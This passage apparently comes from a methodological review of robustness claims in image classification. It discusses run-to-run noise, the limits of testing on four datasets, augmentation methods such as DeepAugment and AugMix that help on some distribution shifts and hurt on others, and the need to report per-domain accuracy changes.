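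Zhang and Bottou's averages cover four datasets, which reduces the effect of luck. If each figure came from one run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of 0.71 points. A method with no effect would then have about a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching ResNet50's gain of 2.0 points, and about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the vision transformer's gain of 0.9 points. The ResNet50 result is therefore hard to attribute to luck in training, but the transformer result is weak evidence by itself.

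Luck is less of a problem with large test sets such as ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues' ordinary networks varied by only about 0.4 points over five runs, so luck is very unlikely to explain DAMP's gain of 3.1 points over three runs.

More training runs can't make up for having few datasets. In Gupta and Sethi's study, plain training beat the method they examined on all four datasets, with four runs per test domain. They tested whether the consistent direction of these differences could be due to chance, treating each dataset as one observation. Four differences can have 16 combinations of signs, and all four signs agree in two of them, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. They therefore don't claim a statistically significant difference. The same limit applies to any new form of dropout tested only on these four datasets.

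### One shift standing in for all of them

A well-tuned method with a repeatable gain may still help with only one kind of shift. Hendrycks and colleagues compared larger networks, self-attention (which lets a network relate distant parts of an image), pre-training on more data, and several kinds of data augmentation. No method helped consistently across all the shifts they tested.

The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet50. The renditions include paintings, toys and embroidery. The storefront classifiers were trained on pictures from North America.

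| Training | Familiar ImageNet photographs | Artistic renditions | Familiar storefronts | Storefronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Painting styles | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |

Two of these methods are closely related to simulated damage. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random number, much as DAMP does with weights. DeepAugment runs the training images through a separate image-processing network while randomly damaging its weights and activations, partly through zeroing and dropout. The distorted images serve as extra training data. DeepAugment reduced the error on renditions by 6.1 points but increased it on French storefronts by 2.4 points. An experimenter who tested only one of these shifts could have concluded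 that DeepAugment improves robustness or that it harms it, depending on which shift they chose.

Hendrycks and colleagues think augmentation may mainly stop networks from relying on texture. This would help with embroidery or toys, but it may not help with French shops, which differ in architecture and design. Augmenting with painting styles fits this explanation, since it made the classifier worse on familiar photographs but much better on renditions. This result is also an exception to the usual trend, in which accuracy on familiar and shifted images rises together.

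Testing on one shift can still be a good substitute for testing on a similar one. Every method that helped with the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C also helped with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs.

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) varied both the kind and the severity of a shift. They used an image generator that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, and drew the training and test pictures from different ranges of those numbers. Ordinary classifiers lost accuracy on all three kinds of shift they created, even though the pictures looked much the same to people. Augmentation made the decline less steep, but accuracy still fell by around 10 per cent. They suggest that augmentation may help by widening the range of training pictures, which makes the test pictures more familiar. If so, the benefit again depends on how closely the training alterations resemble the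 shift.

Even a test on several domains can be misleading if researchers report only the average. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, DynMoE averages 85.2 per cent on PACS, 1.4 points above plain training. It is better on art, cartoons and photographs but 5.4 points worse on sketches. *DGSAM* (2025) also reports the standard deviation across test domains, which would reveal some of this unevenness, since it is about 10 points for DynMoE and 8 for plain training. But a standard deviation doesn't identify the domain that got worse, so researchers should also report the change in accuracy in each domain.
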